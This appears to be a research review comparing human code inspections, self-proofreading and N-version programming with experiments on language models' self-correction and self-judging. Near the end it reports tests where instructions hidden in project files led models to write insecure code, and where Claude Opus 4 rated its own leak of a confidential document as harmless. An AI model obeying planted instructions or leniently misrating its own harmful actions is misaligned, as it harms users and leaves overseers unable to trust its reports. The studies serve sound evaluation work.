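Fagan's main study followed part of a large operating system that three programmers designed and 13 coded. Coding productivity rose by 23%, even after counting the time spent on inspections. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51. A third inspection, after the programmers had tested each unit, took 20 hours more than it saved. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code that had gone through a walk-through.

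People may work harder when they know someone is studying them. To allow for this, Fagan also took a random sample of ordinary work after inspections had become routine, and found a gain of about 22%. Novelty is therefore an unlikely explanation. But he compared this work with the company's earlier experience without inspections, and nobody had randomly assigned projects to be inspected or not, so other changes could have contributed.

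The second case was a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at Aetna, an insurance company, in 1975. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more. Fagan therefore credits the inspections with finding 82% of the errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, 25% fewer than the 62 that Aetna's estimating software had predicted.

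Both Aetna figures may overstate what the inspections achieved. The 82% is an upper limit because the total leaves out errors that nobody noticed. If the program had contained another 10 undiscovered errors per thousand statements, the inspections would have found 38 out of 56, or 68%. The saving was measured against a forecast, so two fast programmers or a generous estimate could have produced it without any inspections. Fagan warns that the IBM figures only illustrate what the method achieved in sample testing and may not be representative.

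The Aetna team also read four to six times faster than Fagan's rates for systems programming, covering more than 500 statements an hour in its meetings. Business programs in COBOL may be easier to read. The high detection figure at that speed casts doubt on using one inspection rate for every kind of code.

Later reports were often favourable too. Jeary, Phalp and colleagues (2011) report in *Can using Fagan Inspections improve the quality of specification in 2011?* that, according to the literature, the method cuts faults by 60% to 90%, yet the industry had largely abandoned it. Fagan blames this on managers' fear of delay, because inspections take 20% to 30% of the effort in the first half of a project. He attributes disappointing results elsewhere to poor execution. He may well be right in many cases, but this explanation makes the method hard to test, because any failure can be blamed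 on poor execution. Fagan also had a commercial interest by then, as his company sold training in the method.

### Do meetings and larger teams find more?

Fagan expected reviewers to find most errors at the meeting, and used preparation mainly to help them understand the work. Votta (1993) examined 50 design inspections in industry to see how many more defects reviewers found at the meeting than they had already found alone. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) gives his result as about 5%. In an experiment with graduate students, Porter and Votta found similarly small gains, which were offset by defects that reviewers had found in preparation but that went unreported at the meeting.

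In the 1997 trial, which Votta also worked on, 30% of the defects, by contrast, first came up at the meeting. Porter and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Votta had earlier studied designs rather than code, design teams were larger, and their members may have prepared more thoroughly because a design defect does more damage.

Neither percentage shows that a meeting is necessary, because people who spent the same hours reading alone might have found the same defects. A column on inspection research in *Communications of the ACM* cites several later studies in which researchers judged meetings unnecessary or probably unnecessary.

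The 1997 trial is more valuable because it used random assignment. It took place at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler of more than 55,000 lines for telephone switches. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 88 code inspections to have one, two or four reviewers besides the author, and one or two separate teams. When there were two teams, the author sometimes had to repair the defects found by the first before the second began. The researchers drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Unlike Fagan's teams, these reviewers looked for defects during preparation and had no checklists.

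Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or having two reviewers work separately, made no difference either. Repairing defects between sessions did not clearly help, and with teams of two it doubled the wait before the final meeting, from about 10 working days to 20. Partway through the trial, the researchers dropped the single-reviewer inspections as ineffective, and dropped the inspections with repairs between sessions because they took too long or brought no benefit.

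Four reviewers found no more defects than two, which is puzzling because different reviewers rarely reported the same defect. Porter and colleagues point out that larger teams rejected more of the issues that reviewers brought to the meeting, and suspect that some of those were real defects. Chance could also explain part of the result, because a lack of overlap doesn't mean much when reviewers find only a few defects. A typical unit had about 300 lines, and reviewers found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or three to four per unit.

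The same scarcity limited what the trial could detect. A simulation the researchers ran beforehand suggested that even five inspections of each kind could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate, but the simulated programs had 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines. Nobody knows how many defects the real programs had. If the rate was closer to the 12 per thousand lines that reviewers found, the trial could have missed considerably larger differences. The comparison of team sizes used 26 inspections by two reviewers and 13 by four. This is good evidence that larger teams did not bring a dramatic benefit, but weaker evidence that they brought none.

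Only 13% of the issues that the trial's reviewers noted in preparation turned out to be defects that affected how the program worked. Of the issues that reached the meeting's final list, 18% were such defects, 60% concerned style or readability, and 22% led to no change. The researchers classified issues from the authors' repair records and interviews with them, so they could have counted a real defect as a false alarm if an author wrongly dismissed it.

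Porter and colleagues conclude that reorganising teams is unlikely to improve inspections much, and that better techniques for spotting defects are more promising. Their data fit this view, but the trial did not test any such technique.

### Authors who review their own work

The best inspection evidence on self-audit comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a method that teaches individual programmers to measure their own work. They record their time and each defect they find, including the stages at which they introduced and removed it. They also review their own designs and code with checklists. This gives researchers data on many authors following roughly the same procedure.

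Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, developers reviewing their own work found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. The analysis controlled for developer ability, among other factors, so better programmers taking more care doesn't fully explain the benefit of slow reviews. However, the developers chose their own speed, and slow reviews may differ from fast ones in ways the records don't capture.

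*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) used records from PSP courses and found that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design. The reviews saved at least as much time later as they took, and the paper recommends reviewing a product before using it in any other activity, such as testing. Kemerer and Paulk's percentage is higher, perhaps because it applies to reviews done at the recommended pace.

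These results contradict the belief that programmers can't review their own code. A practitioner's guide, Methods & Tools' *Personal Quality Management*, also says they can, but only if they follow a defined procedure instead of just rereading the code. The data support the claim that structured self-review finds many defects. They don't show how much the checklist, the pace and the habit of recording every defect each contribute, because PSP teaches them together.

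They also don't show whether authors review their own work less well than someone else's. Measuring that would require another programmer to review the same code under the same conditions. Comparing the PSP figures with Aetna's 82% would not isolate the effect of authorship, because the programs, the procedures and the number of reviewers also differed.

The way defects are recorded may also make self-review look more effective than it is. In Fagan's system, other people test the program and add the defects they find to the total, whereas in a PSP exercise the programmer usually does both the review and the testing. A programmer who has misunderstood the task may miss the mistake in both steps, and it is then never counted. Course exercises are also small, and programmers learn new techniques as they work through them, so it is harder to attribute an improvement to the reviews alone.

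### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Another way to catch mistakes, called N-version programming, is to have several people write the same program and compare the outputs. With three versions, the system takes the answer that at least two agree on. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Engineers had already used pairs of programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling when Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

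Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

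The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independence would predict about 126 such cases. It would predict less than one case in which three or more failed together, and there were 704:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
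|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. That level understates the evidence, because their result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The common faults the researchers had analysed all appeared at both universities, so shared teaching at one of them doesn't explain the pattern.

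Knight and Leveson propose that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove the more unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The remaining errors would then be more alike than the ones programmers originally made, but a system in use contains only the errors that survive testing, so the practical problem is the same.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson also counted two programs as failing together if both were wrong on the same input, even if they were wrong in different ways. Comparing outputs could still expose some of those failures. The result shows that multiplying the programs' failure rates can make an N-version system look far safer than it is. Given these limits, it doesn't show that N-version programming is useless, as Knight and Leveson acknowledge.

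### Which findings could apply to models

Some of Fagan's rules are about people and have no obvious equivalent for a model. A model doesn't need a break after two hours, and four people don't have to find a time to meet. The ban on using inspection results in appraisals helps keep programmers willing to have their errors counted. Fagan also valued inspections because they taught authors which mistakes they tended to make. A model whose weights stay fixed won't learn this from an inspection, although its developer could add its frequent errors to a checklist for the next inspection.

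The findings on pace are harder to apply to models. For a person, 200 lines an hour is a limit on reading speed. The nearest equivalent for a model may be how much work it does on each line, which a user can influence by giving it less code at a time or asking it to trace the logic. This comparison would fit the cases where extra computation corrects a slip, but the PSP data can't show whether it holds for models.

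Two other rules, appointing a reader other than the author and separating the search for errors from their repair, don't depend on fatigue or teamwork. A model that rereads its answer together with the reasoning behind it is in a similar position to a review team listening to the author's explanation, so IBM's reason for the first rule could apply to models too. The second rule is also easy to copy. Both rest mostly on industrial experience rather than controlled trials, so for models they are still only ideas to test.

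The case for reinspecting repairs is stronger, because any person or model that sometimes damages correct work while revising it needs a check on its changes. The case for leaving mechanical errors to software is also stronger. Fagan eventually dropped checklists because compilers and other tools could find many of the items on them, and reviewers did better when they concentrated on the rest.

The Lucent results apply only partly to language models. Meetings involve persuasion, deference and time pressure, which need not arise when several models review a text separately and a program merges their lists. But someone or something still has to pick out the real defects. If they make up only 13% of the items, as in the reviewers' preparation notes at Lucent, adding reviewers also adds a lot of sorting, and a strict sorter may throw out real defects.

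Knight and Leveson's result is the one most likely to carry over to language models. The students worked alone, so their shared failures can't have come from group dynamics, and the faults the researchers describe seem to come from gaps in understanding rather than tiredness. Several attempts by one model come from the same training, so there is even less reason to expect independent errors from them than from 27 students at two universities. The question is practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on chance for diversity. Hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. A team using several model-written programs could do the same by deliberately varying the methods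 the programs use.

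## Laboratory studies of people checking their own work

Psychologists can give people both their own and others' work to check, or disguise who wrote it, which allows a more direct comparison than the PSP records do. Their experiments suggest that people sometimes miss more errors in their own work than in others'. But authors also know their text well, which can make errors easier to spot.

### Why an author might miss an error

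In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason distinguishes slips, in which someone intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which the plan is wrong. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that it needs adjusting, has made a mistake.

Rereading the prescription could fail for three reasons. The first doctor may see "0.5" because that is what they meant to write (expectation). Either doctor may defend the dose instead of checking it (commitment). The junior doctor may read the prescription accurately and with an open mind, but not know that the dose is wrong (missing knowledge).

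People can misread even a simple and important signal when they expect a different one. In Reason's example, train drivers see a red light as green because it is usually green at that point on the line. In familiar tasks, people sometimes accept something that only roughly matches what they expect. Inspectors are also more likely to miss a defect where they did not expect one, or when they have just found another nearby.

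Pointing out the error is one way to distinguish missing knowledge from the other two. If the author recognises the error at once, they had the knowledge but didn't use it.

### Proofreading one's own essay

Psychologists tested how expectation affects proofreading by asking people to spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. After a 20-minute break, participants proofread their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by someone else, or someone else's essay after reading an error-free copy of it. A typical error was "student like" for "student life", which a simple spelling checker would miss because "like" is a real word.

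People found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But they found the most errors in essays they had previewed by reading an error-free copy once, so familiarity isn't harmful in itself. Perhaps people learn from one reading what the text should say, but don't find it so predictable that they stop looking closely.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a two-week break and concluded that the writers' disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity, rather than from anything special about having composed the text. Other experiments support part of this account, since writing a text made it feel more familiar than studying its surface or its meaning did. Commitment is a less likely explanation for these errors, because few people have a reason to defend "student like". Missing knowledge is even less likely, since the participants presumably all knew the word "life".

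Other experiments found that people did better on their own text. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people wrote an essay, then searched it and another participant's essay for a target letter. They missed fewer letters in their own. This is evidence against the idea that people read everything in their own writing less carefully. However, searching for a letter requires less thought about what the text should say than finding errors does, so the two tasks aren't closely comparable.

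Another experiment came closer to ordinary proofreading. A computer program changed function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "the") into other real words, both in a passage the participant had written and in one by someone else. The results favoured the idea that familiarity exposes these errors by making them look out of place, over the alternative that it hides them by making the text predictable.

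It is unclear why this result differs from the one with the student essays. The experiments used different texts and errors, and the effect of familiarity may depend on how strong the familiarity is. Neither result is much evidence about how well people find mistakes of substance. Authors' memory of what they wrote helps them notice when a program has corrupted a sentence, but not when they have misunderstood the subject, because then their memory contains the same mistake as the text. Tests with injected errors could therefore overstate how well people review their own work, as they can for models.

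### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, studied errors in reasoning rather than in typing. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain their choice. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

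On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and argument as someone else's, and attributed a different answer to the participant. This substitute was the correct answer if the participant had originally been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.

When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of the participants said they had noticed it. The main analysis covers 108 people who had not, and 56% of them rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer.

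A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage. The participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and had a chance to change it. Few did. Across the five problems, they changed 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, which is not a significant difference. Writing an argument therefore did little to help people distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. When the researchers later made the labels switch, the results were close to those of the first experiment:

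| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not noticed the switch | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected their own argument for a right answer | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Right before the switch | 44 (41%) | 37 (43%) |
| Right after the switch | 68 (63%) | 55 (64%) |

The second experiment also makes it unlikely that people improved just because they saw the problem again. They had already seen it twice before the switch, and the second look had not raised their accuracy.

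Rejecting the argument meant keeping the substitute answer, so the two rejection rates are in effect a repair rate and a damage rate. The break-even accuracy is about 62% in both experiments, and the participants gained because they started well below that. With the same rates, people who started at 80% would have lost accuracy, because they would have given up about two in five of their right answers.

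This setup made the task easier than a real self-audit because everyone who had been wrong could compare their argument with the correct answer, which they believed to be their own. An author checking finished work usually has no correct answer available. The language models that Sun and colleagues tested also judged far more accurately when the prompt included the correct answer.

Participants could also reject the argument without changing their minds, because rejecting it meant keeping the answer they thought they had given. Some of the apparent criticism may therefore have been reluctance to change an answer. Reluctance alone doesn't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

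Another concern is that the analysis excluded participants who said they had noticed the switch. In the first experiment, this removed 64% of the people who had been right but only 41% of those who had been wrong, so the people left were weaker at the task. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of them were not paying much attention. However, only 32% of those who said they had noticed could identify the problem involved, so many of the excluded participants may have been fooled too.

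The switch changed who had apparently written the argument and also gave the participant an opposing position. This is the most important limitation for research on authorship. Trouche and colleagues emphasise the second change, arguing that people examine an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion and only superficially when they agree. An author always starts out agreeing with their own conclusion.

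Some indirect evidence suggests that the name on an argument matters less than this disagreement. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that presented equally strong arguments as coming from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments. But distrusting a stranger is different from recognising one's own work, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of authorship.

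People can also become committed to a position they never held. In earlier research that Trouche and colleagues describe, experimenters secretly reversed participants' answers to moral questions, then asked the participants to defend the reversed answers. Many did not notice the change and argued in detail for the opposite of what they had said.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be useful in conversation. Someone can start with a weak argument and improve it when the other person objects, which saves the effort of anticipating every objection. If they are right, self-audit is difficult partly because one person has to do work that people normally share.

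### Operators who misread an emergency

People may hold on to a wrong diagnosis even in an emergency, when they have a strong reason to correct their errors. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) draws on a 1987 synthesis of several studies of simulated and actual emergencies at nuclear power plants. When operators had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members with a fresh point of view.

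Operators should find it easier to catch their own slips than their wrong diagnoses. An operator who turns the wrong control can notice that the plant isn't responding as intended, but one who acts on a wrong diagnosis may get the response they intended. People can catch many of their own errors when they can compare a result with what they meant to do. In one experiment, 16 people who thought aloud while solving two statistics problems detected 69% of their errors.

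Woods and colleagues use the term "fixation" for the failure to revise a diagnosis. It often begins with a judgement that was reasonable given the evidence early in the incident. The situation then changes, or new evidence arrives, but the operators discount it or interpret it to fit their diagnosis. Some repeat the same action or check the same readings again and again. Others consider many explanations but never the right one, or insist that nothing is wrong.

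People can fixate on a wrong diagnosis even when they know enough to recognize the right one, which seems obvious to them once someone points it out. Fixation doesn't have to involve pride or stubbornness either. Emergencies produce false alarms and misleading readings, so operators who changed their diagnosis with every new signal would never form a coherent picture. Because discounting odd evidence is often useful, it is hard to tell when to stop.

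The finding about fresh views is less precise than the laboratory results. Someone who joins late may see evidence that the crew did not have when it made its diagnosis, so distance from the original judgement may not fully explain the finding. Woods and colleagues also warn that hindsight can make a warning sign look clearer than it was at the time.

### Delay, a new format or a second reader

Waiting before checking is most promising for errors that writers miss because they see what they expect to see. If extreme familiarity with a text makes writers miss typing errors, they should catch more as their memory of it fades. But they may also forget the details that would make an inserted error look out of place. It is less clear whether delay weakens writers' commitment to what they wrote. Trouche's participants criticised arguments they had written only minutes earlier, but those arguments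 were presented as someone else's, and the experiment did not test delay on its own. Waiting does not help writers catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognise, unless they learn something in the meantime.

A new font or layout might also disrupt authors' expectations by making a text look less familiar. But the experiment with altered function words suggests that a substantial change to the typescript could make other people's errors stand out less. Authors might therefore do better to keep the familiar format when checking a collaborator's edits. Changing it might help them find their own errors, but this is a guess. A new format also does not give authors knowledge they lacked or a reason to disagree with their own argument. A checklist might supply some of that knowledge by naming a problem they would not have thought to look for.

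A second reader could help with all of these causes. They don't know what the author meant to write, they have no earlier answer to defend, and they may know things the author doesn't. But they can lose some of these advantages if the author explains the work first. Woods and colleagues describe ways to keep a fresh view in a team, such as adding someone with a different background, having some members form their judgements separately, or assigning a person or group to criticise the others' conclusions. None of these guarantees that the second reader has the knowledge the author lacks. Many of Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes even though they worked alone.

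### Possible counterparts in language models

Missing knowledge in people has the clearest counterpart in models, which also never learned some facts. A fresh session can't supply those facts, but a document or a model with different training might.

It is less certain that expectation affects models as it does people. A person can skip a word while reading, but a model's input includes every token, so a purely visual explanation doesn't apply. However, if a model gave a false statement a high probability when writing it, it may do so again when rereading it. Starting a new session is only loosely like human forgetting, because it removes the earlier conversation but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

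A model could learn from its training text that people usually stand by what they have just said, and continue its own turn in the same way, without having pride or a reputation to protect. This is a hypothesis, and Trouche's results don't establish it. Tsui's comparison of the model's turn with the user's is relevant, but it doesn't fully match the experiment Trouche and colleagues ran on people. Moving an answer to the user's turn removes the model's apparent commitment to it but doesn't give the model an opposing answer to defend. A closer match would also place a different answer in the model's own turn.

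## Experiments that change only who seems to have written the text

Experiments that keep a text fixed and change only its apparent author have found effects ranging from none to large. Much of the variation comes from the model's task, which may be to correct an error unprompted, rate a finished piece of work, or decide whether to accept a correction.

### The same error in the user's turn and the model's

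Tsui tested models on three sets of questions with wrong answers:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with a wrong answer and no working.
- 1,313 school mathematics problems, with worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake.
- 448 harder mathematics problems, with solutions that language models had got wrong without any prompting to do so.

Each wrong solution appeared either in the user's message, so that the model replied in a new turn, or at the start of the model's own turn, so that the model continued from it. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model went on to reach the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is then

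1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Suppose a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn but only 20 of the same errors in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that recovers from 8 errors in the user's turn and 2 in its own also has a blind spot of 75%, although it is much worse at correcting errors. The blind spot is therefore the relative drop in recovery when the errors are in the model's own turn, not the share of errors it misses. It is negative if the model recovers from more errors in its own turn than in the user's.

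Across 14 openly released models without reasoning training, or with their reasoning mode switched off, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Their average accuracy was:

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

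Models varied widely in how often they recovered from errors in their own turn. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of them, while two Qwen3 models recovered from 0.4%. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% when they solved logic puzzles and tracked shuffled objects.

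The two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. The model has to reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can simply stop when the error is in its own turn, as it does in the example of 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences, and so makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship. The experiment also tests only whether models correct themselves without being asked. They might do better if asked to audit their answers.

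### Training data, "Wait" and steering

Tsui proposes that models rarely correct themselves because their training data rarely contained corrections. People who write or rate example answers for a chat model favour polished ones, which don't include a mistake and its correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in datasets used for this stage of training. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which probably explains part of the difference.

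To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the training examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on the mathematics problems too, so it seems to have learned a general habit rather than new knowledge.

The percentage somewhat overstates the improvement, because on two of the three sets the trained model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% with errors in its own turn but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% with errors in the user's. Without that fall, its remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. The improvement is still large and is good evidence that training data matters, but it is weaker evidence that corrections in the data were the cause, since long reasoning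 may teach a model other useful habits.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had the ability to correct many of these errors and weren't using it. However, "Wait" also keeps the model from stopping and hints that something is wrong. Every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so a model that always changed its answer would have scored well. The results give a kind of repair rate but no damage rate, so they can't show whether "Wait" would raise accuracy overall.

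Tsui then looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each layer of a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's activations when an error was in its own turn and when the same error was in the user's turn. Subtracting this difference at one layer, a technique called steering, made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. Steering at moderate strength raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Tsui calculated the difference using school mathematics problems, but subtracting it also helped on the other two sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was only 18% before steering.

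Steering shows that a model's internal record of the conversation affects whether it corrects itself. The difference in activations could mark the text as someone else's, or it could signal that a message has ended and a reply is due, so steering doesn't show that the model treats the text as someone else's. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it corrected the error, which fits either explanation. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work largely in some other way.

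*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that the role carrying the text matters most and that the word "Wait" is incidental. On this account, a model can still revise the content of its earlier reasoning but can't single that reasoning out as something to criticise. This may be partly right, but "Wait" restores most of the lost accuracy without changing the role, so it is hard to treat the word as incidental.

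### A mathematical explanation that fails

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of how models compute. They treat an error as a disturbance that later computations either amplify or dampen, depending on a number ρ, the spectral radius. Their main theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, meaning that the disturbance does not die out. Another theorem states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction only if its effect, which can't be negative, exceeds

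(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so practically any word should work. The formula is therefore uninformative about "Wait" in exactly the cases where the theory predicts a blind spot. To reproduce Tsui's result, Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, but their own theorem implies that there is no blind spot at that value.

The proof also assumes that an error in the user's message is fixed text while an error in the model's turn is a disturbance in its computations, but in Tsui's experiment both are fixed text. The reported data are also doubtful. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models without any intervention, which is Tsui's average for 14 different models. The figures they list for their four models average about 36% (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%). Neither the theory nor the data is reliable evidence about what causes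 the blind spot.

### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5% average comes from errors that the tested models had not made themselves. Tsui tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own errors in mathematics and factual answers. When these errors appeared in the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

When the errors were in the user's turn, Qwen2.5 7B recovered from 89.5% of the inserted mistakes in school mathematics but only 6.4% of its own mistakes on another collection of mathematics problems. The second collection was harder overall, but leaving out its two olympiad-level sources raised the figure to only 12.5%.

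Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models were capable of catching. That range is also the more relevant figure for anyone who hopes to improve an audit by disguising the author, because it shows that the disguise helped these models catch at most about one error in ten. A direct request to look for mistakes might have caught more. The samples were small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and larger models may be able to catch more of their own mistakes.

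### Rating a finished program

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate their own work instead of waiting for them to correct it. Their main test of correctness used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. A model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) for each problem and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests then determined whether the patch worked. The rating took place in one of three settings:

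- In a new context, the patch appeared in a user's message, with nothing to suggest that the model had written it.
- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and rated it within one response.
- In the next turn, the patch appeared as the model's previous message, and the user asked for a rating.

The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Suppose two passing patches get ratings of 9 and 6, and two failing patches get 7 and 3. Of the four ways to pair a passing patch with a failing one, only the 6 and the 7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and random ratings give 0.5.

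When the model rated its patch in a new context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn and to 0.92 in the next turn. The share of pairs of passing and failing patches ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 11% and 8%, respectively. Ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart. Adding a point to every rating would not have had this effect, because the order would stay the same.

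Missing knowledge can't explain the fall, because ratings of the same patches were almost perfect in a new context. This seems to contradict Tsui's finding that models rarely recover from their own errors even in the user's turn, but Khullar and colleagues used much more capable models and gave them an easier task. A model can give a patch a low rating because it looks suspicious, whereas Tsui's models had to find the right answer. An AUROC of 0.99 is still surprisingly high for judging patches without running the tests, so this result needs replicating. The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave these ratings.

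Placing another model's patches in the rater's own turn was not enough to produce the effect here, as the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The inconsistency about the raters makes this comparison less certain, but in tests with many pairs of models, ratings also rose most when the writer and the rater were the same model. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models must recognise their own work in some way. They also warn that developers who test a checker on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well it will judge its own output.

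The effect also appeared when models judged safety. In one test, the researchers hid instructions in a project's files that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that followed those instructions. Models were up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 right after leaking the document. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

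The direction of the effect was much less consistent with fixed essays that the models had not written. Three of ten models rated an essay as less harmful on average when it looked like their own, and seven rated it as more harmful. Apparent authorship does not always make a model lenient, especially toward text it didn't write.

### Saying "you wrote this"

A prompt can also state who wrote a text without moving the text to a different turn. Khullar and colleagues told models that an insecure patch was their own, that it was another model's, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

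By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that labels alone do shift scores. To keep writing style from revealing the source, they had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose material for a story instead of writing one. Each model repeatedly picked 20 one-sentence story ingredients from the same list of 200. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

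The researchers next took selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels and presented them as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the other label, depending on the quality and on who had really made the selection. All ten judges favoured the selections labelled as their own. The true author made almost no difference.

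Both papers are consistent with a small effect of labels, although they describe their findings differently. Chae and colleagues found an average shift of about 0.4 points, which is 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale. The effect may be easier to detect for stories because no test can settle whether a selection is original, so the label can influence the score more. With code, the larger effect came when the model's own patch appeared in its own turn.

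### Accepting a correction

An author could also resist a correction that someone else has worked out. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word or writing entirely in capitals. They kept drafts that broke at least one instruction. For each, they found a small edit that, according to the program, fixed a violation without breaking any other instruction.

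The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation. A fresh model decided on the same edit in a new conversation that described the text only as a draft response. Neither model learned that the program had approved the edit. Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%:

| Author | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by fresh models |
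|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
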